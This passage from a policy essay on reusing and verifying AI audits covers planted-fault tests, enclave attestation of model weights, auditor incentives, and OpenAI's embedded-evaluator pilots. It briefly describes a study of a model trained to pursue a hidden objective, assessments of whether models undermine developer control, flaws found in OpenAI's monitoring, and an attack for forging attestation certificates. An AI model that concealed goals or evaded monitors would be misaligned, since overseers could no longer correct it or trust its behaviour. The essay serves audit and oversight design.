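To test reuse, one team could work with the March findings while another repeats the whole audit. If only the second team finds a problem, the first may have missed it because it reused earlier findings, but two fresh teams would also disagree about some things. The comparison therefore needs at least two fresh teams, to show how much auditors normally differ. Even moderate-assurance audits cost $1 million or more, so this test could be run on only one developer every few years.

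### Faults planted on purpose

Planted faults are useful because somebody knows the right answer. Larkfield's board could let an outside supervisor leave a former employee's account open, or change the file that defines "older" patients without updating the fairness record. The open account would test the auditor, while the changed file would test the reuse scheme, because the old record would still look valid. The staff who deal with the auditor mustn't know about the faults, and the supervisor should use a copy of the system so that no real patient or secret is at risk.

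In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but it is some of the best evidence available that an auditor's access affects the result.

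Planted tests in other fields can reveal how much inspectors miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests can also keep workers honest. Jin and colleagues mention earlier volunteer computing projects that reduced errors, with little overhead, by mixing in tasks with known answers.

Even a perfect score on a planted-fault test is limited evidence that an auditor is reliable. If an auditor finds all ten planted faults, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the detection rate is 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 74 per cent. That rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A supervisor can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, and these may be easier to find than the real ones.

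### Reviewing every certificate after an incident

Suppose a customer discovers that Larkfield's filters fail on dangerous requests written in Welsh, and that 40 certificates rely on the March test of those filters. Reviewing all 40 would show how far the mistake had spread and whether reuse caused it. If the gap already existed in March, the auditor missed it, and a new audit using the same methods would probably have missed it too. If an update in May opened the gap, the mistake came from relying on the March test after the filters had changed.

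Only this test, of the four, starts from a real failure. It can uncover other failures, as Anthropic's review of its old hacking tests did in July. But incidents are a poor guide to the overall error rate, because nobody reviews wrong findings that haven't yet caused visible trouble. If a scheme has no recorded incidents, its audits may be sound, but it's also possible that their errors haven't caused an incident yet or that nobody noticed the incidents they caused.

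### Tying a certificate to the model in use

The first three tests can all go well even if customers get something other than what the auditor examined, as PIP's patients did. With software, though, this can be checked automatically.

The simplest method is for the auditor to put a digest of the weights in the certificate and sign the certificate. A customer who has the weights can calculate their digest and compare it with the one in the certificate. The hospital group can't do this because the weights stay on Larkfield's servers, so it needs evidence from those servers that Larkfield can't fake.

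Some processors have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The computer's owner is not supposed to be able to see or change what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement listing the digests of the software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a test result to a model in three steps:

1. If the full model is too large for the enclave, the developer makes a smaller version inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the one came from the other.
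2. The auditor sends encrypted tests to a fresh enclave and the developer sends encrypted weights. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result, with signed digests of the tests and the weights. Neither side sees the other's secrets.
3. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the published digest and stops if they don't. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

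The certificate should cover only the version of the model that was tested, because quantization can undo earlier safety training. That casts some doubt on Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion that an audit of the smaller, quantized version can stand in for one of the full model.

Digests can cover more than a model's weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), one Microsoft cloud service publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its system prompt and the software that runs it. Such a list would include several of the dependencies developers tend to leave off theirs.

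*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a similar system designed for reuse. An enclave examines secret code once and issues a certificate, which any number of customers can then check against the code running on their own service. The machine that runs the code doesn't need an enclave, as long as it can reliably report a digest. The prototype only runs a security scanner on a Python script, but the paper outlines how to do the same with a language model's weights.

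### What the proof costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 inside the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip.

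The overhead hardly matters for a short test. A thousand dangerous requests at 500 tokens each would cost $29 instead of 60 cents and take about three days instead of 41 minutes. The same overhead would be impractical for a service with millions of users. The researchers think that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce it to about five times, but they hadn't built that version. The largest models also need many chips working together.

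Checking only samples takes much less computation. AFTUNE lets fine-tuning run on ordinary chips, then repeats selected blocks in an enclave. It added 11 to 36 per cent to the training time of two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and needed at least 131 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. By contrast, Jin and colleagues cite a purely mathematical method of proof that could add 15 minutes to producing a single token.

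*IMMACULATE* (2026) samples the finished service. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks the company for proof only after the answers arrive. The company can't use the certified model only for the auditor, because it doesn't know which requests are tests. This method needs no special graphics chips.

### What the proof leaves open

All these systems can show that a particular model produced a particular result, but they can't fix a bad test. If the March tests had no requests in Welsh, an enclave would still run them correctly and sign a score that leaves out any failures in Welsh.

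Larkfield could also run 20 different audits and publish the best one. Imamura recommends that customers specify which tests they require instead of accepting whatever certificate the developer offers. Schnabl and colleagues publish results to a public log. This would make unfavourable results harder to hide only if the developer had to log every attempt.

Imamura describes an attack on the chips called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to the machine uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal the signing key and can then forge certificates. Imamura therefore wants a neutral company, probably a cloud provider, to host the enclaves. Skerry might be suitable, although it earns money from Larkfield. If someone finds a flaw in a chip's security, everyone who relied on its certificates has to get new ones, even though the models haven't changed.

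Secure hardware can remove one important source of error, a switch between the audited model and the one in use. But an enclave can't be used to check how Larkfield's managers decide on a release. Customers still have to trust a person for governance, incident response and most of the 40-day shared audit.

### Who chooses and pays that person

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks people who rely on AI audits will often be wrong to trust them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* responds to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants licensed private organisations to check AI companies against government standards. In Scholl's summary, Freedman argues that this would keep technical facts apart from politics, while letting the government withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to ensure its standards were met.

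Like Caroline Siegel-Singh, Scholl compares these verifiers to the agencies that rated investments before the 2008 crash. Those agencies also had government approval, but banks could take their business elsewhere, so strict agencies lost customers immediately while lenient ones faced no consequences for years. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and price and do the minimum that the rules require. Some of their customers may prefer that, because other people would bear much of the damage from an AI disaster.

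The obvious remedy is to assign verifiers at random so that developers can't shop around. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. I don't find this part of the argument convincing, because verifiers could still compete for a place in the pool, and for better pay, by finding more planted faults.

There is also good experimental evidence that it matters how auditors are assigned and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some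 of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive. Still, the same kind of auditors doing the same job became far more honest when the factories stopped choosing them.

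*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar fund for AI. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too attached to one company. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that make it harder to choose a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

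### Does sharing make a lenient auditor worse?

If 200 customers rely on one certificate, a careless audit exposes them all, and Larkfield has much more to gain from finding a lenient auditor.

But sharing also makes it affordable to check the auditor. Few customers would pay $300,000 for a second opinion, but split among 200 customers it comes to $1,500 each. Suppose the first auditor wrongly approved five of the certificate's 40 findings. If a second team repeats four of the 40 at random, it has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of those five. An auditor with $5 million of other business to lose would be taking a big risk to please a client who pays $1 million.

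That only works if an auditor that gets caught would lose its business. Scholl points out that governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms because so few would remain, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. AI auditing has even fewer qualified firms. I think reuse is worth the added risk if some of the savings pay for second opinions, but probably not otherwise.

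### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to organise those second opinions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund published analyses of audit quality.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors review completed audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In the 2023 inspections, 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency of this kind. In 2024, the share fell to 39 per cent. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26 to 20 per cent over the same period.

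An auditor can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence, so these figures don't mean that 39 per cent of company accounts were wrong. They also don't apply to all audits, since the inspectors mostly pick the riskier ones. But AI auditors don't yet have agreed standards, so it would be surprising if early AI audits did better. An AI oversight body should inspect some audits at random as well as the suspicious ones, and publish the two sets of results separately.

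### Publishing the conditions of an audit

Until such a body exists, a relying party can at least ask under what conditions an auditor worked. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant for this purpose. According to NPR, it sets minimum operating conditions and includes a list of questions about the evaluation and conflicts of interest. SecureBio acknowledged in an AEF-1 disclosure that it had only four days with Astra.

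METR has been similarly open about its ties to AI companies. It doesn't take payment from them, but it gets free use of their products and early access to models, and it acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with people who work at them. In a field this small, an evaluator with no such connections might not know enough to do the work.

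Disclosure lets the hospital group discount a hurried result and gives it some basis for guessing *e*, as defined earlier, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest or lengthen a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm that also partners with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. According to NPR, the firms' press releases didn't mention this possible conflict of interest. The METR team followed in October.

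OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his promise on 12 September. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the public got only a summary, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses they found in the safeguards it uses. The evaluators hadn't verified this, so anyone who relies on the fixes is relying on OpenAI's word until someone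 repeats the failed tests.

### The dispute over three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the investigation's main technical contact with METR and Redwood.

The three fired safety researchers believe that OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He added in a post that talking to METR was his job and that he suspected the real reason was his warnings about AI agents becoming harder to monitor (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said the company accused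 him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told the Wall Street Journal, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

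Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But an auditor depends on employees to point out what the documents omit, and employees will be less willing to do that if they don't know what they may share. A developer and its evaluator should agree on those limits in writing before the work starts. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

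### OpenAI's four pilots

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November the company named METR as one of its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, reporting by ITPro, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

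| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
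| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but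 agrees that the pilots don't fulfil the pledge.

Some of the terms help relying parties. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, describe its working conditions under AEF-1, and give its uncut findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

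Other terms would make the results hard to reuse. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but that is of little use to a customer. Because each assessor has its own access and rules, nobody can simply combine the four reports into an audit of OpenAI.

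### A trial that nobody seems to have published

As of late November 2026, no published study appears to have tested audit reuse at a frontier developer, though a company may have tried it privately. The closest evidence comes from small software pipelines and other sectors, and neither can provide an error rate for a company like Larkfield.

A first trial need not be large. Four developers could each let an independent body repeat 15 reused findings, chosen at random after the auditor signs the certificate. The body could also plant ten out-of-date records across the four companies. If each repeat took two working days, all 60 would take 120.

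The estimated error rate would be rough. If three of the 60 findings had changed, the best estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 per cent. Accounting for there being only four developers would widen the interval further. Even a rough estimate would be far better for relying parties than the current situation, in which they have none.

OpenAI's pilots might provide a crude version of the test with two auditors. Apollo and METR will both examine how well the company can detect misbehaving models. If neither shares its findings until both have finished, and OpenAI lets them publish enough detail to compare the findings, the overlap would give a first rough idea of how much each auditor missed.
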